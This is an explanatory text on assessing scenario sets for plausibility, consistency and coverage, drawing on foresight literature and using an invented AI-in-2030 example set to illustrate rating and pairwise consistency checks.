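# Judging sets of future scenarios: plausibility, internal consistency and coverage

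## What a scenario set is and what can be judged about it

A scenario describes one way the future might go and the steps that lead there. Companies, ministries and research institutes usually write three to six scenarios and use them together for one decision or question. Such a group is called a scenario set. They write several because a plan that works well in one future may fail in another, and planners who consider only one future will not notice this.

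*Scenario techniques for energy and environmental research* (Guivarch, Lempert and Trutnevyte, 2017) traces the practice of writing scenarios to Herman Kahn, who worked on strategy at RAND, an American research institute, after the Second World War. Kahn told stories about the future as if people living in it had written them, and he borrowed the word "scenario" from film-making. Gaston Berger developed a similar method in France, and several large companies took up the idea in the 1960s, the best known of which was Royal Dutch Shell. Wack, one of the heads of Shell's planning team, wrote in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasts had served planners reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that errors had become more frequent and occasionally enormous since the early 1970s. Looking back on Shell's method in Harvard Business Review (2013), Wilkinson and Kupers hold that it was never really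 about predicting the future.

### Scenarios, forecasts and wanted futures

*Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a much-cited guide, sorts studies of the future by the question the user wants answered: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a given target. A forecast answers the first question. An exploratory scenario answers the second, and need not describe the most likely or most wanted future. The third calls for a normative scenario, which describes a future somebody wants. Planners often combine it with backcasting, which means working backwards from the wanted future to the steps that would bring it about.

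Many practitioners use "scenario" more loosely than this, so *Scenario types and techniques* counts some forecasts as scenarios too, though it concedes that Kahn and his co-author Wiener would have objected. The narrower use is safer for judging a set, because a forecast is wrong if something else happens, but an exploratory scenario is not wrong for that reason. A reader who marks down an exploratory scenario because it looks improbable is judging it as a forecast. Hybrid types are also common in practice, according to Van Notten (2003), who treats "descriptive" and "normative" as two ends of a scale, and likewise "forecasting" and "backcasting".

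Scholars of the field have complained for decades that the word "scenario" has no settled meaning. Spaniol and Rowland (2019) examined this complaint in *Defining scenario*. They searched a library of books, reports and articles for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are", found 405 statements, discarded those that did not define anything, and counted the words in the 77 that remained. The most frequent terms appeared 378 times in total. Words about time, chiefly "future", accounted for 100 of these, words for outside events and conditions for 70, and the group "possible", "plausible", "consistent" and "internally" for another 70. Words for a story or description appeared 59 times (the paper's summary table swaps these last two counts). Words for a set and its parts appeared 57 times, and words for difference between scenarios only 23 times.

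From this word count, Spaniol and Rowland put together a shared definition. Scenarios are stories or descriptions set in the future, about circumstances largely outside the user's control. They should be possible and plausible, and they come in sets whose members differ in a meaningful way. Spaniol and Rowland conclude that the supposed confusion is mostly a habit of speech. That seems right for the school they mainly sampled, Intuitive Logics, a tradition of workshop-based scenario writing that Shell did much to develop. It is less certain for other schools, which work with preferred or probable futures. Spaniol and Rowland also excluded negative statements, such as that scenarios are not forecasts, so their count cannot show how many scholars make that distinction. Difference between scenarios comes last in the count, but this doesn't mean it matters least, because a word count only measures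 how people talk. The low ranking may help explain why people tend to judge scenarios one at a time.

### Factors, levels and combinations

Comparing stories as stories is hard, so analysts take them apart. A factor is one uncertain matter on which the scenarios differ, a level is one of the alternative outcomes of a factor, and a combination is a choice of one level for every factor. Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, illustrate this with an imaginary Finnish company that sells electricity. It has six factors, among them the electricity price, the focus of energy regulation and the rate at which customers leave. Three of the factors have four levels and three have three. The number of combinations is the product of the numbers of levels:

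4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728

The product grows very fast. Ten factors with four levels each already give 4¹⁰, a little over a million.

A scenario set is always a very small selection of the possible scenarios, because nobody can write them all up and few people could keep even ten apart. Seeve and Vilkkumaa note that people struggle to compare many scenarios that differ in kind, and RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, warns in its foresight handbook that a set of more than four takes a lot of explaining. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, advises analysts to examine many scenarios but report only a few.

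A popular way to select scenarios is to pick the two factors that seem most important and most uncertain, take the extremes of each, and write one scenario for each of the four pairings. This is quick and gives clear contrasts, but RIVM reports that experience with it has been mixed. The two factors often depend on each other, so the four pairings are not equally plausible, and planners gave little attention to pairings they found very unattractive. Two factors were also often too few for the problem. Three factors with two levels each give eight combinations, and four give sixteen, so the analyst again has to select among them.

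A combination is only part of a scenario. It leaves out the order of events and what causes what, so two writers could start from the same combination and produce stories with little in common. A reader can find some faults in the combination alone, but others appear only once somebody has written the story.

### One scenario or the whole set

A reader can judge some properties of a scenario without looking at the other scenarios. A scenario is internally consistent if its levels and events do not contradict one another. It is plausible if there are stated reasons to think it could happen. Calling a scenario plausible does not assign it a numerical probability, and a plausible scenario can still be rather unlikely.

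Other properties belong only to the set. Diversity is how far the scenarios differ from one another. Redundancy means that some scenarios repeat what others already show. Coverage is how much of the range of relevant futures the set includes, and anyone measuring it has to specify what they are counting, such as levels, outcomes or types of future.

Scenarios that are each good on their own can still make a poor set. Suppose the Finnish company commissions four scenarios, all consistent and carefully argued, but electricity is expensive in every one. A reviewer who reads them singly will find no mistake, yet the company will learn nothing about how to live with low prices. Redundancy is also a fault of the set. If two scenarios describe much the same future, neither is at fault, and dropping either one fixes the problem.

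Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, describe two faults of this kind. The first, which they call conservatism, is that all the scenarios stay close to what people regard as business as usual. The second is a lack of balance, where the set mixes some cautious scenarios with some extreme ones for no particular reason. They propose a method for finding sets whose scenarios differ as much as the factors allow. When they applied it to the existing storylines behind the emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, they found that the storylines were not maximally diverse. This is a modest finding, since hardly any set composed by hand would be, but it shows that even a prominent set can have room for improvement that reviewing each storyline alone would miss.

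A set can also be very diverse and still have gaps in its coverage. Seeve and Vilkkumaa point out that a method that picks combinations as far from one another as possible may leave out some levels entirely, including ones the participants thought relevant.

Set-level properties also can't replace the other properties. Adding an absurd scenario makes a set more diverse, because it differs greatly from every sensible one. This is presumably why researchers who select scenarios by computation look for both kinds of quality. Aalto, Kuosa and Stucki aim for a few scenarios that are as plausible and as diverse as possible, and Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario search*, add comprehensiveness, which is close to what coverage means here. These aims probably conflict, because the futures that are easiest to defend tend to resemble the present, and therefore each other.

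### How the purpose changes the standard

How much each of these properties matters depends on what the set is for. In *Simulation-based generation and analysis of multidimensional future scenarios with time series clustering*, Steinmann, van der Zwet and Keijser (2024) say that the value of scenario work for decisions depends on whether the set is fit for its purpose. PBL tells analysts to define their objectives first and adjust the scenarios to them.

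Coverage matters a great deal when a scenario set is used to test a plan, because the plan goes untested in any future the set leaves out. Guivarch and colleagues distinguish two approaches. One is to span the range of plausible futures as widely as possible. The other is to start from the plan and look for the conditions under which it would do badly. The two can lead to different sets, because a plan may fail in a scenario that adds nothing new to the range and be unaffected by an extreme one.

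Scenarios meant as a warning have to meet far fewer criteria. RIVM has built several of its public health studies around a single "trend scenario", in which current trends continue and the government adopts no new or stronger policies. The aim is to show which problems are coming, so that people can debate what future they want instead. Diversity is not a criterion because there is only one scenario, but readers need to understand that it depends on these assumptions. RIVM says a major risk is that readers will mistake the trend scenario for a prediction, and admits that users do not always get enough warning of this.

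For opening a debate the standard shifts again. The usual example is Mont Fleur, a conference centre outside Cape Town where a South African team met for three workshops of three days each, while the country was negotiating its way out of apartheid. According to the summary in Deeper News (2019), the team considered many stories and agreed on four that its members believed to be plausible and relevant:

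- Ostrich: there is no negotiated settlement, and the government remains non-representative.
- Lame Duck: there is a settlement, but the transition is slow and indecisive.
- Icarus: the transition is rapid, and the new government pursues populist economic policies that it cannot sustain.
- Flight of the Flamingos: the government's policies are sustainable, and the country takes a path of inclusive growth.

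The scenarios were meant to stimulate debate, not to develop definitive truths, according to the South African opinion site Thought Leader. Mind Tools, a publisher of management training, adds that they had little research or quantification behind them, unlike those that businesses use. That would be a serious defect in an investment plan, but for a debate it matters more that people from different camps recognise the futures as ones that could happen to them, and the team's agreement is some evidence of that. The set is also a hybrid, since three of its futures read as warnings and the fourth as an invitation. The South African government later published a similar set, Policy Co-ordination and Advisory Services' *South Africa Scenarios 2025* (2008), which describes three paths as if looking back from 2025 and was also intended to provoke discussion, as it states.

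### The example set: AI in 2030

A small invented example makes the checks easier to follow. It is a set of exploratory scenarios about the state of artificial intelligence in 2030, built to test plans, and it has four factors.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| A. Pace of AI progress | A1 stalls; A2 continues; A3 accelerates |
| B. Control of AI systems | B1 reliable; B2 patchy; B3 fails at scale |
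| C. Government response | C1 little that binds; C2 national rules; C3 international limits |
| D. Who has the strongest systems | D1 a few firms; D2 many |

Factor B concerns whether the people who build and run AI systems can keep them doing what they are supposed to do. A factor should lie mostly outside the user's control, and whether factor C, government response, does so depends on the user. A business has to live with the government's response, but a ministry that drafts the rules partly chooses the level itself. The horizon is short for foresight work. RIVM suggests about 25 years for public health but thinks even ten may be a challenge for technology.

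The four factors give 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations. The example set uses four of them.

| Scenario | Combination | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | A2 B1 C1 D1 | Progress continues, control is reliable, governments adopt little that binds, and a few firms have the strongest systems. |
| Best | A3 B1 C2 D1 | Progress accelerates, control is reliable, there are national rules, and a few firms have the strongest systems. |
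| Worst | A3 B3 C1 D1 | Progress accelerates, control fails at scale, governments adopt little that binds, and a few firms have the strongest systems. |
| Middle | A2 B2 C2 D1 | Progress continues, control is patchy, there are national rules, and a few firms have the strongest systems. |

These four scenarios are only named outlines, and nobody has proposed them as a serious picture of 2030. The choice of these four from the 54 is one of the things to judge.

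### The order of the checks

The judge starts with the criteria, because how much each one matters depends on what the scenarios are for. The judge then checks each scenario separately: whether its parts fit together, whether its causes support its outcome, whether there are grounds for thinking it could happen, and whether the people and institutions in it react to events around them. The next step is plausibility screening, which means dropping scenarios that are not plausible enough, preferably without losing the surprising ones. After that, the judge assesses the remaining scenarios as a set, checking how different they are, whether they include the outcomes that would make a plan fail, whether comparing them with generic types of future reveals a missing scenario, and how well a best case, a worst case and a middle case serve as a set. The judge can then apply the whole sequence to a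 published set of AI futures.

The checks on single scenarios come first because counting an impossible scenario overstates the set's coverage. Dropping or rewriting a scenario changes the set, so the set-level checks then have to be run again.

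## Choosing quality criteria and rating scenarios against them

Researchers have published several lists of criteria for judging scenario sets, which differ in length and purpose. Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025) note in *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method* that there is little research on how to classify or ensure the quality of a scenario. The judge therefore still has to decide which criteria to use, how to score them and how many people should score them.

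### What the published checklists contain

In intelligence analysis, Dhami, Wicke and Önkal (2022), in *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*, rated scenarios for completeness, relevance, plausibility, coherence and transparency. Önkal and Dhami (2025), in *Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique*, applied the same five criteria to scenarios that people had written with another technique. Coherence is close to internal consistency, and transparency is close to traceability, a reader's ability to follow how the writers made a scenario and what they assumed.

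Gall, Vallet and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Solutions for Uncertain Futures*, compiled a much longer list to help designers choose among existing sets of scenarios, because writing new ones takes a lot of time. They arrived at 24 criteria, 13 of them new, by reading the literature, interviewing six experienced users of scenarios and holding a workshop with six academics. The criteria concern how the scenarios were made and their attributes, content and presentation. The list also marks whether each criterion applies to a single scenario or to the set.

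Kuusi, Cuhls and Steinmüller (2015), in *The topical collection on quality criteria for futures research*, present six criteria for a set of scenarios as a whole, because they think it misleading to judge one part without the others. The set should have a wide enough scope, include the most important possible futures, and cover all kinds of causally relevant facts with as few scenarios as possible. Many kinds of users should be able to understand it, and its key customers should benefit from it. A wider scope usually takes more scenarios, so few sets will do well on all six criteria.

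Other lists add criteria. Curnin and colleagues, who work on crisis management, took their criteria from the foresight literature and included creativity. *Quality Key Figures for Developing Future Scenarios* proposes only three measures for selecting scenarios: normal distribution, consistency and differentiability. *The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios* (Crawford and Wright, 2022) uses one standard to judge how scenarios are made and another to judge their content.

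The table shows where the main criteria appear. For Gall and colleagues, it includes criteria they review from earlier work. The middle column is partly a matter of judgement, because most of the lists do not sort their criteria this way.

| Criterion | Applies to | Appears in |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency or coherence | single scenario | Dhami and colleagues; Gall and colleagues; *Quality Key Figures* |
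| Plausibility | single scenario | Dhami and colleagues; Gall and colleagues |
| Relevance to the user | scenario and set | Dhami and colleagues; Gall and colleagues; Kuusi and colleagues |
| Transparency or traceability | scenario and set | Dhami and colleagues; Gall and colleagues |
| Completeness | scenario and set | Dhami and colleagues; Gall and colleagues; Kuusi and colleagues |
| Difference between scenarios | set | Gall and colleagues; *Quality Key Figures* |
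| Number of scenarios | set | Gall and colleagues; Kuusi and colleagues; Crawford and Wright |
| Creativity | scenario and set | Curnin and colleagues |
| Implications for action | single scenario | Crawford and Wright |
| Participation of people affected | process | Gall and colleagues; Crawford and Wright |
| Revision as events unfold | process | Crawford and Wright |

Consistency, relevance and completeness are the most common criteria for a scenario's content. Creativity is rarely included, which is odd because many people use scenarios to challenge what an organisation expects. Crawford and Wright, however, do not include consistency in their two yardsticks, and they used plausibility only to decide which texts to study. They accepted a scenario as possibly plausible if it referred to known things, such as the industry concerned, and stated causal relations that a reader could follow.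 A scenario could therefore do well on both yardsticks and still contradict itself.

Completeness has two meanings. For a single scenario, it presumably means that the story addresses the issues its question raises. For a set, it means something like coverage. If two raters have not agreed on which meaning to use, they can give different scores even when they agree about the scenarios themselves.

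The number of scenarios is easier to agree on. Gall and colleagues think that two scenarios lead to either-or thinking and that twenty are too many to work with. Most of the people they interviewed used three to five. Crawford and Wright, citing a comparison by Amer, Daim and Jetter (2013), say that most of the literature recommends up to six.

### Trained writers and the five criteria

Dhami and colleagues trained people to use the cone of plausibility, a technique in which the writer lists the drivers of a situation, makes an assumption about each, and then changes the assumptions to get other futures. The participants imagined that Turkey had banned Syrian refugees from entering, and wrote scenarios for the following six months. They produced three on average, which the researchers could describe as a baseline, a best case and a worst case.

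The scenarios were significantly more likely to be of high quality on coherence than on the other criteria. Quality did not differ between baseline, best-case and worst-case scenarios. The scenarios that participants wrote first were more likely to be of high quality on relevance and transparency than the ones they wrote afterwards.

Coherence is probably the easiest of the five criteria to meet, because a short story with few events has little room for contradiction. A writer can make a scenario more coherent by cutting things out, but this also makes it less complete. Coherence still belongs on the list, since a contradiction is a serious fault. But if most scenarios pass, passing is weak evidence of overall quality. Raters should also score plausibility separately, so that they don't rate a story as plausible just because it is coherent.

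Tiredness may explain the effect of writing order, or the participants may have used their best ideas first. In either case, a reviewer should read the last scenarios in a set with particular care, and a team can have its members start with different scenarios. Önkal and Dhami also examine writing order, along with the number of drivers a writer uses and the indicators a writer flags for monitoring.

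### Two yardsticks and 213 Covid-19 scenarios

Dhami and colleagues studied scenarios written for an experiment, while Crawford and Wright studied scenarios that organisations had published for their own reasons. Wright and another colleague, Cairns, had complained that people were mass-producing pandemic scenarios with little connection to the communities concerned. To test this, Crawford and Wright collected scenarios from the first half of 2020, along with a few older ones about pandemics. They found 262 candidates and kept 213, from 43 publications.

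Their process yardstick has three criteria: affected people should take part, the scenario writers should use a structured method that others could repeat, and they should revise the scenarios as events unfold. The content yardstick also has three: there should be several scenarios; the storylines should combine political, economic, social and other forces, including the self-interested actions of powerful people; and the scenarios should have implications for what the affected communities could do. Two raters who knew scenario planning but not the researchers' propositions sorted every scenario into categories based on these criteria.

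| What the raters recorded | Result |
|---|---|
| Authors worked at arm's length from the people concerned | 77% of scenarios |
| Decision-makers took part | 25 scenarios (12%) |
| Authors did at least some group work | 55% |
| Written for general use | 65.7% |
| Exploratory, without a preferred outcome | 62.9% |
| Describes a single point in time | 85% |
| Low complexity | 83.1% |
| Includes implications for action | 16 publications |

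Crawford and Wright rate most of the processes as low quality and the content as mixed. They count the large share of exploratory scenarios as a strength. The main weakness is that 76% of the scenarios were simple snapshots, often a single paragraph or a few bullet points.

The results support the complaint, but some of the figures need care. The article's figure of 7.5% for the share of the data with implications for action comes from dividing 16 publications by 213 scenarios. Dividing by the 43 publications instead gives 37%, which is still a minority. The unit of counting affects the other percentages too. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research and forecasting business, wrote 48 of the scenarios, or 23%, so its habits strongly influence the totals. The sample is also mostly in English, and consultancies may publish more readily than others because they hope to attract clients.

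Crawford and Wright also compared the most frequent words in these 48 scenarios with those in the 25 that decision-makers had worked on. "Countries", "global" and "economy" were common in the first group, and "patients", "students" and "port" in the second. Crawford and Wright take this as a sign that participation makes scenarios more specific. It may, but the 25 scenarios were about hospitals, schools, shipping and a city from the start, and a consultant writing alone about a hospital would also mention patients.

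One process criterion, the use of a structured method, was hard to apply because most organisations did not reveal whether they had used one. Crawford and Wright had to write to authors for missing information. Judges will often face the same problem, which is one reason why Kosow, whose work Kuusi and colleagues summarise, treats traceability as a basic criterion.

### How many criteria, and on what scale

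A long checklist is thorough, but people may stop using it properly. Gall and colleagues' checklist has 24 indicators, and one of their interviewees considered 18 too many for a group exercise. The checklist may still suit a designer working alone. For a group, the number of judgements matters more than the number of criteria. With five criteria and four scenarios, each rater makes 20 judgements, and every further criterion applied to each scenario separately adds four.

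Six criteria seem enough for the example set of AI futures in 2030, whose purpose is to test plans. Raters can judge each scenario for internal consistency, plausibility, relevance and traceability, and the set as a whole for diversity and coverage. With four scenarios, each rater makes 4 × 4 + 2 = 18 judgements. The list omits creativity because diversity and coverage should cover most of what it would assess here. For a set meant to open a debate, it would make sense to add creativity and relax traceability.

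Pass or fail is the simplest scale, but it can hide large differences between the cases that pass. Crawford and Wright found that five organisations had revisited their scenarios, but only one had redrafted them in the light of new information. Of the other four, the accounting and consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers updated the data in its report but repeated its two scenarios word for word, and the market research company Kantar published new scenarios for a different industry without mentioning the old ones. All five would pass if the criterion were that scenarios had been revisited, but four would fail if it required them to have been revised.

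A third answer, "cannot tell", is useful when a scenario is not developed enough to rate. Steady, Best, Worst and Middle are still outlines with no steps that lead to 2030. A rater can check whether their levels clash, but has no basis yet for judging whether the events could happen, so neither a pass nor a fail on plausibility would be justified. A scenario does fail on traceability if readers cannot follow how it was developed, even if the authors worked carefully in private.

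Scores from 0 to 2 give more detail than pass or fail, but people are tempted to add them up. Suppose Worst is a gripping, well-sourced story in which governments adopt few binding rules, but its ending depends on an international treaty that limits AI training. It gets 0 for consistency and 2 each for plausibility, relevance and traceability, a total of 6 out of 8. Middle is duller and gets 1 on all four, a total of 4. The scenario that contradicts itself therefore ranks first. Giving consistency more weight would correct this ranking, but in other cases high enough scores on the other criteria could still make up for a contradiction.

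It is safer to treat consistency and plausibility as minimum requirements and to report the other scores side by side. *Quality Key Figures for Developing Future Scenarios* instead describes going back and forth between the three measures until they are in balance. That can work if consistency is a matter of degree, for instance when two levels seldom occur together but could. Greater contrast may then justify some loss of consistency, but it does not justify an outright contradiction.

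### Raters and their disagreements

At least two raters are needed, because one rater's scores can't show how much the scores depend on who gives them. A third helps to show whether one rater is out of line with the others. Who the raters are may matter even more. In Gall and colleagues' workshop, one group playing a local authority and another playing a private company ranked the same four sets of transport scenarios by how useful they would be.

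| Scenario set | Local authority | Private company |
|---|---|---|
| Banister and Hickman (Delhi) | 1 | 2 |
| French government | 2 | 4 |
| Carbone4 | 3 | 1 |
| Futura Mobility | 4 | 3 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Here the differences in rank are 1, 2, 2 and 1, their squares sum to 10, and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 10)/(4 × 15) = 0. This is weak evidence because there were only four sets and a few academics playing the roles, but the reasons they gave make sense. The local authority wanted scenarios it could adapt to its own area. The company wanted technical detail, and some of the sets didn't cover ride-hailing, which was its business. Averaging the two rankings would produce an order that neither group had chosen.

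With pass or fail judgements, the share on which two raters agree is easy to work out but can flatter them. Suppose they judge 20 scenarios for plausibility. Both pass 14, both fail 2, and each passes 2 that the other fails. They agree on 16 out of 20, or 80%. But each of them passes 80% of the scenarios, so if they were judging at random at that rate they would still agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

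κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. With four scenarios, kappa is too unstable to be much use, so it is better to print every judgement.

People often find it easier to agree on which criteria matter than on what score a scenario deserves, and a study of clinical training suggests the same pattern. *Development of a Simulation Scenario Evaluation Tool (SSET)* describes a checklist for evaluating the written scenarios that clinical instructors use in training exercises. The developers asked experts about six proposed components. Kappa ranged from 0.44 to 1.0 for including the components, but from 0 to 0.49 for the scale and its anchors, which describe what each score means. After revisions, the experts agreed significantly on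 all items except one. The evidence is indirect because the experts were judging the tool, not using it to rate scenarios.

This is a reason to write down what each score means and to try the scale on a few scenarios from outside the set. Curnin and colleagues tested agreement between raters with scholars and practitioners before using their method on the data they wanted to analyse. If the raters disagree in the trial, the judge can reword the criteria without redoing the real ratings.

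The judge also has to decide how to handle any remaining disagreements. The two raters in Crawford and Wright's study first worked separately, then met several times until they agreed on everything. Discussion helped them notice, for example, that one publication's three scenarios were really a single continuous one. But percentages based on agreed categories do not show how often the raters differed at first, and agreement may only mean that one of them gave way. A report can include both the separate and the agreed ratings, with a sentence on each unresolved disagreement. Some of these disagreements will come from a vague criterion or an unclear text, and the judge can fix those. Others come from different interests, as with the local authority and the company, and readers should know about them.

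A language model can serve as an additional rater if it goes through the same trial. People first rate a sample independently, and the judge then checks whether the model agrees with them about as well as they agree with one another. The judge has to check each criterion separately, because a model that passes nearly every scenario will seem reliable on coherence, where most may deserve a pass, but be useless on plausibility. Running the same model twice does not give two independent raters, and a model that wrote the scenarios should not be their only rater.

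### The objection that checklists reward tidiness

Some critics will say that these criteria reward the wrong thing. A coherent, well-documented scenario can be dull, while an untidy one can make a board of directors see a danger it had ignored. Goodspeed, an urban planning scholar whom Gall and colleagues quote, holds that the main test of scenarios should be whether they influence decisions.

Some evidence supports the critics. *Structure in creativity* examines nine European case studies in which workshop participants wrote storylines, and finds that tools for structuring the work can make the results less creative, though the effect seems to vary by tool. These tools were for writing scenarios, not judging them. Still, writers who know the checklist in advance will probably write to satisfy it, so it may be wise to introduce it only after the first draft. The study also favours using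 indicators to measure scenario quality, so its results are not a case against criteria.

Influence on decisions is also hard to test. Gall and colleagues note that many other things happen over the years a scenario covers, consultants keep their work confidential, and the staff who took part move to other jobs. Crawford and Wright could not find out what effect the Covid-19 scenarios had on anyone, so their criteria rest on the literature's view of good practice, not on proof that highly rated scenarios led to better decisions. Even if influence could be shown, it would not be enough, because a vivid scenario that contradicts itself may well change a decision for the worse.

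A checklist can include usefulness, as Crawford and Wright's does with implications for action, but a yes-or-no rating gives little information about how useful the scenarios are. Of the 16 publications rated "included" on this criterion, one advised cutting interest rates and spreading good hygiene practices. Another, from the Minnesota Department of Health, listed measures for schools in enough detail to cover floor markings in waiting areas.

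The objection is strongest when people use a checklist to rank scenarios or reject them automatically. The Mont Fleur scenarios, for instance, would have scored poorly on traceability. Low scores do less harm if the judge treats them as points to investigate. It also helps to ask a few intended users, before they see any scores, what they would do differently after reading the set. If they cannot name anything, the set has a problem even if it scores well on coherence.

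## Checking that the parts of a scenario fit together

A contradiction is easy to miss in a well-written scenario because the two conflicting statements may be pages apart. To find it, the judge can go back to the combination of levels behind the story and examine the levels two at a time. This takes patience, but the only mathematics needed is an average.

### Rating pairs of levels

The rater picks two factors from the list, takes one level from each, and asks whether both levels could be true in the same future. Seeve and Vilkkumaa use a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. In the example set of AI futures, +3 means that the two levels support each other, 0 means that neither makes the other easier or harder to accept, and −3 means that they cannot coexist. Seeve and Vilkkumaa label −3 "strongly inconsistent", which is a little weaker, and the difference affects what to do with such a pair.

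Each pair of levels needs only one rating, because the rater does not consider which level causes the other. Levels of the same factor need no rating, since a scenario has only one of them. The ratings go into a consistency table with one block for each pair of factors. In the example set, blocks AB, AC and BC have nine cells each and AD, BD and CD have six each, which makes 45 ratings.

The consistency of a whole combination is the mean of the ratings of its pairs:

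c̄(s) = [2 / (J(J − 1))] × Σ c(mᵢ, mⱼ), summed over all pairs of factors i < j

Here s is the combination, J is the number of factors, mᵢ is the level of factor i in s, and c(mᵢ, mⱼ) is the rating of two levels. A combination contains J(J − 1)/2 pairs, so the fraction in front of the sum divides it by the number of pairs.

Seeve and Vilkkumaa illustrate the calculation with three of the six factors for their imaginary electricity company: who the competitors are, how many customers leave each year, and how fast technology changes. These have 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. In one of them, firms from other industries have entered the market, yet few customers leave and digital technology develops slowly. The new competitors score −3 with low customer loss and −3 with slow technology, while low customer loss and slow technology score +3 with each other. The combination's score is the mean, (−3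 − 3 + 3)/3 = −1. If the competitors are instead the traditional private and municipal companies, all three pairs score +3, so the mean is also +3.

Seeve and Vilkkumaa calculate the mean for every combination, keep the highest-scoring ones without setting a pass mark, and choose a small, varied set from these. They used ten factors with four levels each in a project for Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization, which is responsible for keeping vital production and infrastructure running in a crisis. This gave about a million combinations, and the analysts kept the 10,000 most consistent.

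### The Worst scenario under two rules

In the example set, Worst is the combination A3 B3 C1 D1. The ratings and reasons below are invented, like the set itself.

| Pair | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A3 B3: progress accelerates, control fails at scale | +2 | Developers have less time to test each new system. |
| A3 C1: progress accelerates, little that binds | +1 | Few rules slow the developers down. |
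| A3 D1: progress accelerates, a few firms lead | +1 | Fast progress is expensive, and few firms can pay for it. |
| B3 C1: control fails at scale, little that binds | −3 | Governments would not leave failures on this scale without binding rules. |
| B3 D1: control fails at scale, a few firms lead | 0 | Control can fail whether few or many have the strongest systems. |
| C1 D1: little that binds, a few firms lead | +1 | Nothing forces the leading firms to share their systems. |

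The mean is (2 + 1 + 1 − 3 + 0 + 1)/6 = 2/6, or about 0.33. Worst passes if any positive mean is good enough. It fails if a single −3 excludes a combination, because it pairs control failing at scale with governments doing almost nothing about it, and that pair scores −3. The same score excludes every combination that contains the pair, whatever the pace of progress and whoever has the strongest systems, which makes 3 × 2 = 6 of the 54, including Worst.

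The argument for excluding any scenario that contains a contradiction is that good ratings for other pairs don't remove it. Averaging also gives each contradiction less weight as factors are added. A single −3 is one of six ratings when there are four factors, but one of 45 when there are ten. The electricity company's odd market had a mean rating of −1 with three factors. Using all six factors adds twelve pairs, and if each were rated +1, the mean would rise to (−3 + 12)/15 = 0.6, although both clashes would remain.

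A high cut-off gives some protection. The company's hundred most consistent combinations score between 1.2 and 1.73, and the odd market would need to average 1.75 on its twelve new pairs to reach 1.2. Worst would also miss that cut-off. But a cut-off from one table means little in another, because it depends on how generous the raters were.

The argument for averaging is that raters make mistakes. Seeve and Vilkkumaa object to exclusion because it can discard an interesting combination over one perceived inconsistency. In the company's table, a single mistaken −3 between new competitors and loyal customers would remove 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 combinations. Exclusion also makes the result depend on one point of the scale. If the rater of Worst had given −2 instead of −3, the mean would have risen only from 0.33 to 0.5, but under the exclusion rule the scenario would have passed instead of failing.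 When two raters disagree about whether a pair deserves −3, they should therefore discuss it rather than take the midpoint of their ratings, which would cancel the exclusion.

Both rules can be used in the same table. Seeve and Vilkkumaa mention a scale whose lowest value is minus infinity. A single pair with that rating makes the mean minus infinity, whatever else the combination contains. The rater can then reserve this value for impossible pairs and let all other conflicts count towards the mean, but still has to decide which pairs are impossible.

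### Contradictions, facts and values

Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, describes a version of the check used in general morphological analysis, a method of studying a problem by splitting it into factors and going through their combinations. Raters mark each pair as fitting, possible but borderline, or impossible, and one impossible pair rules out every combination that contains it. Ritchey thinks three marks are usually enough, because a finer scale suggests more knowledge than the raters have. Even Seeve and Vilkkumaa consider a five-point scale sufficient when no factor has more than three levels, as in the example set.

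Ritchey also asks raters to record what kind of conflict they have found, and distinguishes three.

A logical contradiction follows from the meaning of the words. In a study of Sweden's bomb shelter programme, two of the factors were where to build shelters and the aim of the policy. Building in "only largest cities" contradicts the aim that "all get same shelter quality", and recognising this takes no knowledge of bombs.

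Whether a combination conflicts with known facts depends on what people have learned about the world. In a Japanese study of disaster planning, raters ruled out pairing earthquakes with a strategy of preventing the hazard. Ritchey adds that earthquakes cannot be prevented yet. The "yet" matters for scenarios because the rater has to ask whether the fact will still hold at the scenario's date. A limit of today's technology is a weak reason to exclude a combination set in 2030, and a weaker one if the scenario also assumes that technology advances quickly.

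A conflict with values means that two levels should not go together, because the pairing is either bad practice or morally wrong. Swedish fire chiefs told Ritchey's group that giving every rescue service specialised equipment for hazardous-materials accidents without training was possible but bad policy, so they ruled the pairing out. That makes sense in a model for designing a rescue service, but it would be a mistake in an exploratory scenario, because bad policy can happen. A ministry official rating the AI example might similarly give "progress accelerates" and "little that binds" a −3 because governments ought to regulate fast-moving technology. The judge should strike out such a rating, or keep it only as a note on how unwelcome the future would be.

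Johansen (2017), in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, uses only the first two grounds, excluding combinations that are impossible either logically or in the real world. The scenarios are for Norwegian defence planning, and their factors are the actor, its goal, its method and its means. These two grounds are the right ones for exploratory scenarios, but judgments about logic deserve more trust than judgments about facts. Two raters who understand the levels in the same way will nearly always agree about a logical contradiction, but they can easily disagree about the facts.

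In Worst, the −3 is a judgement about facts. The words "fails at scale" don't rule out governments that adopt few binding rules. The rater thinks governments don't behave like that, but "cannot coexist" is a strong way to put it. A rating of −2 would be easier to defend, and Worst would then pass under both rules. Even then, the judge should not ignore the conflict. The judge can report the lowest rating next to the mean, for instance "0.33, lowest −3 (control fails, few binding rules)", and send the scenario back to its writer.

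The writer can then change a level, for example from C1 to C2, so that there are national rules. The rater has to reassess three of the six pairs after this change, because three pairs include factor C. Alternatively, the writer can keep the level and explain why governments stay inactive. The pair ratings are not enough to judge whether this explanation is believable, because that depends on how institutions react to events.

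### Unusual is not the same as inconsistent

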